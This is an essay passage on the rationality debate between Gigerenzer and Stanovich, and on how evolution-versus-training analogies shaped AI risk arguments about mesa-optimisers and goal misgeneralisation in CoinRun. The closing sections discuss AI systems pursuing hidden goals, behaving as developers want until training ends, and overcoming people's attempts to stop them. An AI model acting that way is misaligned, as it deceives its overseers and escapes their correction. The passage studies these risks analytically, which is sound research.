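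The two explanations lead to much the same practical advice for the mammography problem, which is to use whole numbers and show which groups are part of which. They differ more in what they imply about human nature. The simpler explanation, that people can reason about groups they can picture, seems better supported, because nothing in these experiments requires a mental mechanism specialized for frequencies.

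### How much error remains

Later researchers often found much lower success rates. When Barbara Mellers and Peter McGraw tried some of the problems on their own students, the overall success rate was less than half that in Salzburg. They suggested that the Salzburg students had improved with practice by working on 30 versions. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that the Salzburg students had done slightly better on the first problem than on the rest. They thought differences in mathematical schooling were a more likely reason for the gap.

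The two teams also agreed that natural frequencies hardly help with the cab problem. Mellers and McGraw thought the format might matter less when nothing in a problem is rare, as in the cab problem, where 15 percent of the cabs are blue. But the Salzburg students benefited from natural frequencies in problems with base rates of 30, 36 and 80 percent. Something else about the cab problem seems to limit the benefit, though nobody knew what it was in 1999.

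In 2017 Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined the results of 35 articles from twenty years of research. On average, about 4 percent of people solved problems of this kind when given probabilities, and about 24 percent did when given natural frequencies, so three-quarters still failed with the easier format. A 2018 study by Patrick Weber, Karin Binder and Stefan Krauss found one reason. Many participants who were given natural frequencies converted them back into probabilities and then couldn't complete the calculation, perhaps because school had taught them that probability problems must be solved this way.

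Someone who fails with percentages might succeed with counts, so her failure doesn't show that she can't reason about evidence. But only about a quarter of people succeed with counts, and far more should if people were good intuitive statisticians who only needed the right input.

### What Yudkowsky's tutorial kept and left out

Yudkowsky knew some of this research before he wrote about biases and global risks. *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning* (Yudkowsky, 2003) begins with the mammography problem and works through it with 10,000 women instead of 1,000. The tutorial lists Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's 1995 article in its bibliography, defines natural frequencies correctly, and applies them to plastic eggs, some of which are blue and some of which contain pearls. Yudkowsky also recommended presenting all medical statistics as natural frequencies, which he considered the obvious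 next step.

He was less careful with the results. He wrote that only around 15 percent of doctors solve the problem with percentages and that 46 percent do so with natural frequencies. He probably took these figures from the 1995 article, the only work on natural frequencies in his bibliography, but its participants were students, who scored 16 percent with probabilities and 46 percent with natural frequencies. The 1998 study of physicians, which he did not list, found 10 percent and 46 percent, so he was probably right about the 46 percent by coincidence. He also wrote that normalised counts help a little, although Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had found no benefit from normalised frequencies.

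Yudkowsky had a sensible reason for teaching the formula as well. The chance that a mammogram detects a cancer is a fact about the examination, so it should stay at 80 percent even in a group where cancer is more common. Someone who knows the separate probabilities can then work out the answer for a new group. Two critics of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage made the same argument in 1999. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that these probabilities often change together. For example, mammograms detect a smaller share of cancers in younger women, who also have cancer less often. Yudkowsky also warned that one should test whether the detection rate stays constant.

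The tutorial gives a mixed picture of human reasoning ability. It opens with the claim that Bayesian reasoning is "inherently difficult for humans to grasp with our built-in mental faculties", then immediately adds "Or so they claim". Yudkowsky goes on to teach the subject through abilities he thinks people are born with, including a sense of numbers as positions on a line. But towards the end he tells readers to pay more attention to base rates to make up for "our built-in inadequacies", and in his reading list he describes the 1982 heuristics-and-biases anthology as a terrifying catalogue of errors. He treated natural frequencies as a good way to explain things to a mind that reasons badly, whereas Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had used them to question whether the mind does reason badly.

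Cosmides and Tooby's article on statistics is not in the bibliography, but Yudkowsky used other work of theirs. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, his long paper from the early 2000s on how to design an AI, draws on their criticism of the idea that the mind is a general-purpose learner which culture fills with content. His companion chapter on AI and global risk uses their argument that complex adaptations must be nearly the same in all humans to explain why people wrongly expect an AI to think as they do. Both arguments come from a 1992 essay on evolution and culture. Yudkowsky accepted their general view of the mind as a collection of evolved parts but did not discuss their claim that some of these parts are good at statistics.

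He had fair grounds for not adopting that claim. The evidence for an evolved frequency mechanism was weak in 2003 and has weakened since, and his remark that natural frequencies help only about half of people was, if anything, too optimistic. But the 1995 article also supported a more modest conclusion, that much of the error in these experiments depends on how the experimenter presents the numbers. That result, in a paper he cited and used, should have made him more cautious about calling the failures built in.

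## What did Stanovich add to the great rationality debate?

In nearly every experiment described so far, some participants gave the textbook answer, but both schools argued mostly about the people who didn't. In the late 1990s the psychologists Keith Stanovich, of the University of Toronto, and Richard West, of James Madison University, asked which people gave the textbook answer. They thought that if the people who follow a textbook norm also reason best in general, that is some reason to trust the norm.

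Stanovich also gave the sides names that many writers have adopted. Gigerenzer credits him with the phrase "great rationality debate" as well, but Tetlock and Mellers (2002) had already used it as the title of a review.

### Panglossians, Apologists and Meliorists

Stanovich's labels distinguish views about the gaps between how people reason, how they should try to reason given their limits, and how an ideal reasoner would. Panglossians, named after the optimistic Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, see no gaps, because they think people already reason as they should. Apologists accept that people fall short of the ideal but think they do about as well as their memory and computing power allow. Meliorists think people reason worse than they could, and want to teach them to do better. In an essay for Quillette, Stanovich wrote that it seems right to call people irrational only when they could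 have done better.

The clearest Panglossian is the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. In 1981 he argued that the norms of reasoning rest on ordinary people's intuitions, so no experiment could show that ordinary people are basically irrational. He attributed their mistakes to temporary causes such as inattention. Kahneman answered that critics like Cohen recognise only two kinds of error, "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists".

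Stanovich counts Kahneman and Tversky as Meliorists, though they spent more effort documenting errors than curing them. He and West put Gigerenzer with Cohen, because Gigerenzer also lets facts about how people reason influence the choice of norm. They quote him writing fondly of the early days of probability theory, when mathematicians changed their equations if reasonable people disagreed with them. Stanovich and West also noticed that critics of this kind question a norm only when most people in an experiment violate it. This is a fair complaint about how the critics choose their targets, but any one of their criticisms could still be right.

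The label fits Gigerenzer badly. He accepts that people's judgements can fail, and he has taught doctors to reason better by presenting the numbers differently. In the Quillette essay, Stanovich associates that remedy with the Apologists and gives Steven Pinker as an example. But Gigerenzer isn't an Apologist either. Apologists accept the textbook norm as an ideal but think people are too limited to reach it, a view he and Goldstein criticised in 1996. Gigerenzer prefers to distinguish three views of human nature, which he calls *Homo economicus*, Homer Simpson and *Homo heuristicus*. He holds the third, that people succeed by using heuristics that suit their environment, so he would not describe himself as defending people's logic.

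### The argument from individual differences

Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual Differences in Reasoning*, considered four ways to defend someone who gives a non-standard answer. She may have had a momentary lapse, or lacked the mental capacity to work out the standard answer. The psychologists may have applied the wrong norm, or she may have understood the question differently from how they meant it. Stanovich and West argued that one can test these defences by looking at who gives which answer.

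If errors were only momentary lapses, a person who slipped on one problem would be no more likely than anyone else to slip on the next. In two studies, however, scores on different reasoning tasks had correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.40 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), which random lapses can't explain. Hitchcock (2000), in a review of Stanovich's book *Who Is Rational?*, notes an exception in one study, where scores for statistical reasoning and for evaluating arguments were not significantly related.

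They measured mental capacity mostly by students' total scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test. The table shows how strongly these scores correlated with giving the standard answer, or with avoiding the bias, on each of eight tasks. About 180 students took part in the first study and about 530 in the second.

| Task | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a conclusion follows logically when common knowledge suggests otherwise | 0.47 | 0.41 |
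| Choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule | 0.39 | not used |
| Preferring statistics from a large sample to one vivid case | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Judging an argument apart from one's own opinion | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Judging from a table of data whether two things are related | not used | 0.24 |
| Testing one factor at a time | not used | 0.22 |
| Not judging a decision by how it happened to turn out | not used | 0.17 |
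| Not judging a bad result more harshly because a better one is easy to imagine | not used | 0.21 |

The researchers combined the second study's seven tasks into one score, which had a correlation of 0.55 with the SAT. SAT scores thus account for about 30 percent (0.55 squared) of the variation between students. Capacity matters, but some students with modest SAT scores gave the standard answer on all seven tasks, so most of the other students could probably have done so too.

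The argument about norms uses the idea, from a 1974 article by Paul Slovic and Tversky, that it counts in a principle's favour if people accept it more readily the better they understand it. Stanovich and West applied this to differences between people, reasoning that more able and more reflective people should understand a problem better, so their answers are a clue to the right norm. They added that scores on mental tests almost always correlate positively with one another. If psychologists had been marking the wrong answer as correct, one would expect brighter students to score no better than the rest, or worse.

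Some critics had already accepted that this kind of evidence was relevant. One was Norman Wetherick, who objected to the standard reading of the card task. Each card in the task has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the four cards show A, D, 3 and 7. Participants are asked to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The standard answer is to turn over the A and the 7, because only a card with an A and a number other than 3 would break the rule. Many people choose the A and the 3. Wetherick wrote in 1971 that the problem would deserve investigation if people who gave the standard answer turned out to be more intelligent, but that he had seen no evidence that they were.

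Stanovich and West later gave 214 students a version of the Wason selection task about travel destinations. Only 17 gave the standard answer, and their average SAT score was 1,270, compared with 1,187 for everyone else. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater had defended the popular choice as a sensible way to gather evidence, but the 97 students who made it averaged only 1,195. The SAT difference between students who gave the standard answer and the rest was smaller when the rule was about the legal drinking age, which 143 of 215 students tested correctly, and it nearly disappeared when the rule was about a shop manager approving large sales.

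The Linda problem gave a similar result. Of 150 students, 121 ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable than the bank teller, and their average SAT score was 82 points below that of the other 29. Gigerenzer and others had explained the majority's ranking as an intelligent guess about what the experimenter meant. If so, one might expect more able students to make that guess more often, but they made it less often. Still, over half of the students in the top quarter by SAT score made it too, so it was hardly a sign of low ability. When the question was about frequencies, the difference in ability shrank or disappeared, which fits Gigerenzer's view that the format causes much of the difficulty.

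### Where the pattern fails

On several well-known problems, more able students were no more likely than others to give the standard answer. SAT scores had almost no relation to overconfidence and none to the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their choices.

In the cab problem, 15 percent of cabs are blue, and a witness who is right 80 percent of the time says the cab was blue. Bayes's rule gives a 41 percent chance that it was. Students who answered above 70 percent, relying mainly on the witness, had higher average ability than those whose answers were closer to the Bayesian one. When the researchers explained the Bayesian argument, few students changed their answers in its favour.

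In another experiment, students chose what they would need to know to diagnose a disease in a patient with a rash. About 42 percent asked how common the disease was, but their SAT scores were no higher than those of students who didn't ask. Students who wanted to know how often healthy people have the rash did score higher.

Stanovich and West applied their argument about ability consistently, even when the results did not support a norm from the heuristics-and-biases programme. They took these results as a sign that the Bayesian norm might be wrong for such problems, or that participants might have understood the questions differently.

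However, this method can mislead badly. In Stanovich and West's version of the Harvard Medical School problem, which was about AIDS, students who thought a person with a positive result was more than 90 percent likely to have the disease had higher average ability than those who answered below 10 percent, even though the right answer is about 2 percent. Stanovich and West later found that the pattern partly reversed when they removed the confusing phrase "false positive rate". Researchers therefore need to know how people read the question before using ability as evidence for a norm.

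The correlations have also changed with the way Stanovich measures reasoning. An article on the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* page gives a range of about 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and many kinds of probabilistic and scientific reasoning. Stanovich gave higher figures in *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, an interview with the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman for the newsletter Beautiful Minds. The interview is undated, but he cites a 2024 paper in it. On a long test battery he developed with West and Maggie Toplak, cognitive ability correlates at 0.45 to 0.55 with probabilistic and scientific reasoning, and at 0.25 to 0.35 with avoiding framing effects, anchoring and overconfidence. Overconfidence had almost no relation to ability in the studies he and West reported in 2000, so it would be unwise to base a norm on any one of these figures.

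Myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of what one already believes, is a clear exception, as Stanovich and colleagues (2013) report that it has very little relation to intelligence. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that myside bias is rational, so the lack of a correlation with intelligence doesn't refute a norm either.

### Does ability show which norm is right?

The SAT partly tests mathematics, and students who do well on it have learned to ignore the story in a question and find the calculation the examiner wants. The textbook answer to the Linda problem requires the same skill. Peter Ayton, a psychologist who commented on the article in the same journal issue, suggested that when a task is ambiguous, people with more education or motivation may treat it as mathematics while others reason differently, and he saw no reason to condemn the others for that.

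Stanovich and West answered this kind of objection by arguing that modern societies increasingly demand abstract reasoning, so life "is becoming more like the tests". That is a good reason to learn abstract reasoning, but it doesn't show that someone who read Linda's description as part of an ordinary conversation made a mistake.

Jonathan Baron, another commentator, accepted the textbook norms but rejected this way of supporting them. He compared them with arithmetic. If someone adds two drops of water to two others in a flask, the drops may run together, but nobody concludes that two and two don't make four. In his view, norms come from analysing a situation, and even expert consensus can't replace that analysis. Ayton compared the method to an election in which "votes are weighted according to IQ". He also pointed to evidence that adults make an error about costs and benefits that young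 children and animals avoid, so greater ability doesn't always go with the textbook answer.

Baron's objection seems logically right to me, but the argument is still somewhat useful. When two groups offer competing readings of a question, it helps to know which reading people adopt after thinking harder. Stanovich and West claimed little more than this when they wrote that individual differences might change how plausible each explanation seems.

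### Algorithmic and reflective minds

Stanovich and West also found that ability did not explain all the differences in students' scores. After they removed the part of each score that SAT results could predict, students who did well on some tasks still tended to do well on others. Those students also gave more open-minded answers to questionnaires about how they think.

Stanovich explains this with a three-part theory of the mind. In the 2000 article, he and West gathered a dozen similar theories under the names System 1 and System 2, which Kahneman later made famous. System 1 is a collection of processes that start automatically when triggered, such as recognising a face or applying a well-practised rule. System 2 can override them and reason about imaginary situations. In the Beautiful Minds interview, Stanovich says that System 2 is defined by its ability to keep an imagined situation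 separate from the person's picture of the real world, not by its speed.

He then divides System 2 into an algorithmic mind and a reflective mind. The algorithmic mind is the capacity to sustain such reasoning, and intelligence tests measure it. The reflective mind consists of a person's goals and habits of thought, including whether she questions her first answer. An intelligent person who seldom does this can therefore reason badly.

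A reasoner also needs what Stanovich calls mindware, the acquired rules and knowledge used in reasoning. A doctor might see a positive mammogram and think that the patient almost certainly has cancer. He may never have learned that base rates matter, which is a gap in his mindware. He may know it but not notice that it applies here, which is a failure of the reflective mind. Or he may notice but lose track of the calculation because his algorithmic mind can't sustain it. If he has practised such problems for years, the right method may come to him automatically, as part of System 1. Mindware can also be harmful, such as a false theory that explains away all evidence against it.

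This account fits the results on natural frequencies quite well, because a better format reduces the knowledge and effort the doctor needs. The account also casts doubt on using a single score for rationality. Stanovich told Kaufman that rational thinking is a mixed set of skills with no general ability behind it, and that publishing a composite score was one of his greatest regrets.

### Benign and hostile environments

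Kaufman suggested that Stanovich treated System 1 as mostly irrational. Stanovich answered that the great majority of its individual outputs are highly rational, and that he should have stressed this more. He said that researchers on heuristics and biases had deliberately chosen problems where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong.

Stanovich distinguishes benign environments from hostile ones. A benign environment contains cues that heuristics can use, and nobody in it adjusts their behaviour to exploit people who rely on those heuristics. In a hostile environment, the cues mislead, or other people arrange them for their own advantage.

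This concedes a great deal to Gigerenzer, because it makes the value of a heuristic depend on the environment. But it also adds that other people may exploit the heuristic, a possibility his best-known tests leave out. Those tests asked about the sizes of German cities, and nobody was trying to make a city look larger than it was. A company, however, can advertise until shoppers recognise its name, whether or not its product is good. A shopper who relies on recognition may then choose badly, even if the same heuristic serves her well in a geography quiz.

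An environment can also turn hostile without anyone intending it. Stanovich and West gave the example of a talented school musician who arrives at university and meets many others who are just as good. Her confidence was justified at school, but if she keeps it she may stay too long in a career that won't work out. They thought such conflicts between System 1 and a person's goals were rare but could be important. They also gave Gigerenzer's side credit for improving environments, and admitted that Meliorists often miss chances to do so. This leaves little of the general dispute over whether heuristics are good or bad. The two sides can still disagree about how much of modern life is hostile, which neither the city tournament nor the Linda problem measures.

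At the end of the interview, Kaufman asked Stanovich whether he worried about AI as a threat to human existence. Stanovich pointed to the 2024 paper by Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen and did not mention heuristics or biases. Tubert and Tiehen use ideas from his book *The Robot's Rebellion* about people's ability to judge their own desires. They argue that an AI with this ability could choose to change its deepest values, and Stanovich agreed that the risk follows from his own arguments.

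### Is there still a disagreement?

In *Ending the Rationality Wars*, Samuels, Stich and Bishop (2002) tried to settle the debate by separating each side's core claims from its rhetoric. They compared the heuristics-and-biases programme with evolutionary psychology, in which they included Gigerenzer's work on probability.

They found two core claims in the heuristics-and-biases programme. The first is that people's intuitive judgements regularly depart from appropriate norms on many problems involving probability. The second is that many of these departures happen because people use heuristics that sometimes work and sometimes fail badly. They treated the much stronger claim, that untrained people have only defective heuristics to reason with, as rhetoric. No experiment supports that claim, and Kahneman and Tversky had denied it in 1983, when they wrote that using such heuristics "does not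 preclude the use of other procedures".

On the other side, evolutionary psychologists' core claims are that the mind contains many specialised systems, that some of these handle reasoning, and that they evolved to solve our ancestors' problems. Their rhetoric is that cognitive illusions "disappear" in the right format. But they admit that experimenters can design problems that fool people, and they would have little reason to look for formats that improve people's answers if the original answers had not been wrong.

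Samuels and colleagues conclude that neither side has reason to reject the other's core claims, although they accept that some real disagreements remain. Their argument is more convincing against the slogans than against Gigerenzer's main objections from 1996. The first core claim assumes that researchers have found the appropriate norm, which he disputes for the Linda problem, and the second assumes that a label such as representativeness explains an error. Neither side's core claims include his later claim that simple rules can predict better than regression when data are scarce. So the quarrel about whether people are rational "on the whole" may well be empty, but there are still substantive questions about which norm to apply, how good the explanations are and how well simple rules perform under uncertainty.

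### How Stanovich's version reached LessWrong

Readers of AI risk writing had several early chances to come across Stanovich's argument. In December 2005 someone posted a draft of Stanovich and West's article to a mailing list hosted by the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation, though there is no sign that any AI risk writer read it there. Stanovich and West also published the argument as a chapter of *Heuristics and Biases*, one of the four books Yudkowsky recommended.

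Luke Muehlhauser did much more to spread it. In 2011 he wrote an introduction to the cognitive science of rationality for LessWrong and asked readers to send it to their friends. He took its main theory from Stanovich, including mindware, the three minds, and the idea that people are "cognitive misers" who avoid effortful thought when they can. He then listed techniques for overcoming errors. The only work by Gigerenzer in his long bibliography is the 1995 article with Hoffrage on natural frequencies, which he cited for one of these techniques. Gigerenzer had used that finding to defend human reasoning, but Muehlhauser, like Yudkowsky in his tutorial, used it to help people correct their errors.

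Muehlhauser's version was also harsher than Stanovich's. He wrote that the judgements of fast, automatic processes "are often wrong", whereas Stanovich says that most of them are right. One reader complained that the post made these processes sound like an enemy, when people depend on them even to pick up a cup. Another cited a 1981 study in which doctors used base rates quite accurately in clinical judgements, although they usually failed at explicit statistical problems. A third pointed out that AIs would need fast processes of their own, because perfect rationality is never the best policy when time and resources are limited.

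Other LessWrong members also learned about the rival view from Stanovich, its critic. The member who asked why the site had said so little about Cosmides and Tooby introduced their position with a passage by Stanovich and West, who called it Panglossian. Another post listed Gigerenzer as a Panglossian and referred readers to one of Stanovich's books for a discussion of whether the two sides really disagreed. Members could also read about Gigerenzer's own work in a summary Sotala wrote in 2009. But someone who knew the rival view only as the claim that human reasoning is already perfect would have had little reason to read further, and would not have learned that Gigerenzer studied when heuristics succeed and when they fail.

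## If people can defy their genes, what follows for trained machines?

System 1 can work against the person who has it, even though it is a product of evolution and usually works well. Stanovich argued in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004) that this happens because evolution favours whatever gets genes copied, which isn't always good for the person. Writers on AI risk have used much the same idea to argue that a machine trained to do one thing may end up pursuing another.

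### Replicators and vehicles

Stanovich took the terms "replicator" and "vehicle" from Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). A replicator is something that makes copies of itself, such as a gene. A vehicle is the organism that carries replicators, and its success in its environment affects how many copies they leave. Stanovich follows Dawkins in thinking that humans exist because bodies like ours were good at getting genes copied. Many people assume the reverse, that genes exist to help organisms reproduce themselves. But parents pass on a random half of their genes, so by the fifth generation a descendant shares only about 1/32 of an ancestor's.

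Genes have no aims, and Stanovich admits he kept Dawkins's most provocative language to disturb his readers. His literal claim is that natural selection favoured automatic tendencies that led our ancestors to leave more descendants, whether or not those tendencies improved anyone's life. According to Metapsychology's review of the book, System 1 usually serves both a person's interests and the genetic "goal", but follows the genetic "goal" when they conflict. A person can then use System 2 to examine a desire and decide against it. Stanovich's phrase "robot's rebellion" covers both this understanding of evolution and the improvements in thinking that let people set their own goals.

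*What drives the human*, a review in Prospect, gives two examples. A shopper may try to resist a chocolate bar, though she often gives in. Couples use contraception to have the pleasure of sex without the reproduction that made the desire for it so common. The examples differ in that the shopper's System 2 opposes her craving, while a couple using contraception satisfy their desire and avoid only its usual result. So people can prevent the outcome that selection favoured without overriding System 1.

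Genes can specify a bacterium's response to nearly every circumstance, but a long-lived animal meets too many new situations for that. Engineers face a similar problem with a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take too long for them to steer it from Earth, so they have to give it general goals and enough intelligence to pursue them. System 2's flexible planning must have helped our ancestors reproduce on average, which would explain why it evolved, but people can also use it in ways that leave fewer descendants.

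Stanovich would judge people's reasoning by how well it serves their own goals, including modern ones. But Cosmides and Tooby (2021), in *Adaptationism*, ask what justifies judging human reasoning by methods that people developed for purposes such as science and understanding markets, and answer "Nothing." The AI argument doesn't depend on who is right, because both sides accept that people do not spend their lives trying to spread their genes.

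### From taste buds to training

Yudkowsky wrote about the same gap in two blog posts in November 2007. One of them, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, takes its title and main idea from Tooby and Cosmides. Fifty thousand years ago, a taste for sugar and fat led people to scarce and valuable food. People still have that taste, but ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors ate. Someone deliberately trying to spread her genes would not eat a cookie unless she was starving.

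In *Thou Art Godshatter*, published two days later, Yudkowsky asked why evolution had not simply made people care about reproduction. He answered that brains learned from rewards for millions of years before any could reason about distant consequences. An animal can't work out that eating fat in autumn will help it have offspring in summer, but it can learn to seek food that tastes good. When humans later became able to plan, they planned how to get what already felt rewarding. They invented condoms because the brain rewards sex without checking whether it will lead to children.

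Neither post draws a conclusion about training AI. The second even suggests a reason for optimism, because Yudkowsky imagined a human engineer who would write the goal of reproduction directly into the brain and so avoid the problem. But developers of neural networks don't write goals into them in this way. They choose a score and let an algorithm, usually gradient descent, adjust the network's parameters in small steps that improve it. The analogy with evolution then becomes much closer, and the argument runs as follows:

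1. Natural selection favoured genes only by how well they spread.
2. It produced minds that pursue other things, such as sweet food and sex, which used to go along with reproduction.
3. Once people could plan and their surroundings had changed, they pursued these things in ways that no longer led to reproduction.
4. Training also selects a system by its results, without specifying what the system will pursue.
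5. A trained system may therefore pursue something that merely went along with high scores in training, and may go on pursuing it when the two come apart.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave this argument its technical vocabulary. An optimiser, in their sense, searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it does no searching. Training is an optimiser, which they call the base optimiser. If it produces a network that also searches for good plans, that network is a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. They write the relation like this:

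θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

θ stands for the network's parameters and π for its policy, the way it acts in each situation. In the first part, training selects the parameters whose policy does best on the training objective, O_base, so it scores only what the network does. In the second part, the network selects the policy that does best on its own objective, O_mesa. Suppose a network earns reward when a lamp is on, and pressing a button is the only way to light it. A network that values light and one that values pressing buttons will behave identically and get the same score.

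Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might favour a substitute goal. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chance of having children twenty years later. Disliking pain is much easier. If a substitute is reliable enough, pursuing it frees computation for better planning. This argument is close to Gigerenzer's reasoning about heuristics, though they cite nobody from his programme.

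Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the argument central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". They use it against the natural idea, described in AI Frontiers' summary of the book, that developers who keep selecting for friendly responses will end up with friendly AIs.

Nothing in these works suggests that the argument came from Stanovich. Neither he nor Dawkins appears in Yudkowsky's two posts or in the 35 references that Hubinger and colleagues list. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the 2025 book, doesn't mention them either, but it cites the biologist George Williams, whose work had influenced Dawkins. A blogger did review Stanovich's book in *Rebelling Against Our Genes* (2007), less than three weeks after Yudkowsky's second post, and found the book's advice disappointingly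 modest. The common source is probably evolutionary biology in general. Yudkowsky reached a conclusion like Stanovich's but credited Tooby and Cosmides, whom Stanovich attacks in his book.

### A hidden goal or an outdated response?

Yudkowsky's account of taste buds is also ecological. A response that fitted one environment now operates in another, and it doesn't need to have a goal. If we think of a mind as a large set of such responses, we should expect it to fail when its surroundings change, but we don't need to suppose that it had secretly been pursuing another goal.

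A commenter on the first post came close to this view, arguing that organisms do maximise their expected fitness but their expectations are out of date. He also thought that contraception need not reduce fitness, since parents with fewer children can give each of them more. Other readers replied that a chess computer does evaluate its position, whereas hardly any animal evaluates its fitness. An animal that has never represented fitness can't have mistaken expectations about it.

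The difference between a goal and a fitted response matters because they lead to different predictions. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the agent may go to a red object, either because it has the goal of reaching red things and plans how to do so, or because it has learned to move towards any patch of red. If a wall blocks the direct path, an agent with the goal should look for a way round, while one with the fitted response may keep walking into the wall. If it were powerful, the agent with the goal would be more dangerous because it could overcome obstacles, including people's attempts to stop it.

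Humans don't fit neatly into either category, because they have evolved drives but also plan. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how evolution at first gave animals fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light, and later gave them drives. Evolution gave people hunger, and they worked out for themselves how to open a fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese. The ecological reading explains hunger well, but it doesn't explain fridges or condoms, which took planning. Applying the human case to a machine requires showing that training produces a planner as well as a set of responses. Hubinger and colleagues accept that it may not, and contrast humans with plants, which they think merely carry out heuristics that evolution selected.

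### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something its developers did not intend. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 10 for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end during training, but in the tests it could be anywhere the agent could reach.

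The trained agent still got past the obstacles, but it often missed the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The researchers then trained other agents on levels in which the coin was sometimes in a random place. The more often this happened in training, the less often an agent ignored the coin in the tests.

In the language of ecological rationality, the right-hand end was a cue to the coin's location, with a validity of 1.0 in training and very little validity in the tests. Relying on this cue always worked in training, so the agent didn't need to look for the coin itself. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent had the goal of reaching the wall or had just learned to keep moving right and avoid trouble. *CoinRun* (2023), which describes an attempt to fix the problem, shows how hard it is to infer goals from scores. Its standard agent did slightly better than expected in the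 new levels, but the researchers thought it might just have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that a fairly small change in training removed the failure. When the researchers placed the coins at random within the rightmost 20 percent of each level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. This gives the ecological reading some support, because the failure depended on how varied the training environment was. But we would expect the same result if the agent had a goal, since more varied levels give it more evidence about which goal earns reward.

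The remedy was easy partly because the experimenters knew that the coin's position was the problem. Developers of a more general system may not know which features of its training occurred together by chance. The 2023 researchers tried to reduce this difficulty by letting an agent keep learning in the new levels without any information about rewards there. They report that it learned to go for the coin, but the method still required access to the new levels.

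### Is training anything like evolution?

Hubinger and colleagues did not expect their comparison to survive close scrutiny. In a footnote they call it "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. An existence proof needs only one case, and humans are a case in which selection for one thing produced minds that pursue others. But we can't infer from one case how often this happens, or whether gradient descent will do it.

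Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks that evolution and AI training differ too much for one to tell us about the other. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) responds to a prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead while the methods that kept earlier systems safe stop working. Supporters of this prediction point out that human abilities grew very quickly after a long period of slow evolution. Pope attributes that growth to a peculiarity of biology. An animal does nearly all of its learning during its life, and that learning is lost when it dies because only its genes are passed on. Once humans could pass on a good deal of knowledge through culture, that knowledge accumulated and their abilities grew rapidly. AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than briefly training millions and discarding what each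 one learned, so they have no similar waste to eliminate.

This is a good objection to expecting that kind of leap, but it has little bearing on which goals a system will learn. Pope addressed goals more directly in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Evolution could shape people's desires only indirectly, through genes that affect how a brain develops and learns. Engineers train the whole network directly, so he doesn't think evolution's failure to control human goals is much evidence that engineers will fail to control a network's goals.

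Part of this dispute comes from psychology. In reply to the LessWrong question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, which then runs within each lifetime. He placed Yudkowsky and Soares closer to Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby, who give such learning a smaller role. If Byrnes is right, training a network is more like a person learning from experience than like the evolution of a species. That comparison still gives some reason for concern. Another LessWrong member, who did not find the evolution analogy useful, thought some kinds of AI might come to care about things that had merely accompanied reward, because people's learning seems to work that way.

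Others object that nobody supervised evolution. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to breeding, where people choose which traits to encourage and can change course when they dislike the results. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that if careful people continuously bred animals or humans for friendliness, the method might keep working until the offspring were far more capable than present-day humans. But breeders can correct only what they notice. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a system that understands its training well enough to behave as its developers want until training ends.

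Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent and natural selection are very different, but think the difference makes the problem worse. A human genome has about 3 billion bases, each one of four kinds, so it holds about 750 megabytes, far too little for a complete guide to when lying is safe. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that genes for being a real friend were therefore a simple way to produce people who looked like good friends. A network trained by gradient descent can store vastly more patterns, so it could learn to produce friendly conversation without becoming friendly.

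The same difference might make a hidden goal less likely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the small size of the genome may have favoured brains that search for plans, because a general method of planning takes less space than a long list of responses. A network has more room for such a list. Yudkowsky and Soares's "wild guess" was that one large language model from 2024 consisted mostly of fairly shallow memorised patterns, along with some deeper structures. They did not expect this to last, and wrote in August 2025 that newer models already seemed less shallow.

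If both the similarities and the differences between evolution and training are supposed to show that AI will go wrong, then the comparison with evolution adds little support for that conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that friendliness is a very small target, which almost any process will miss. That may be true, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue on LessWrong, makes a similar complaint. When a pessimist called Doomimir offers human evolution as his empirical evidence, a sceptic called Simplicia replies that she has been hearing the same analogy for fifteen years and was hoping for research on gradient descent itself. In the CoinRun experiments, which are research of that kind, the agent's behaviour depended heavily on how much the training levels varied.

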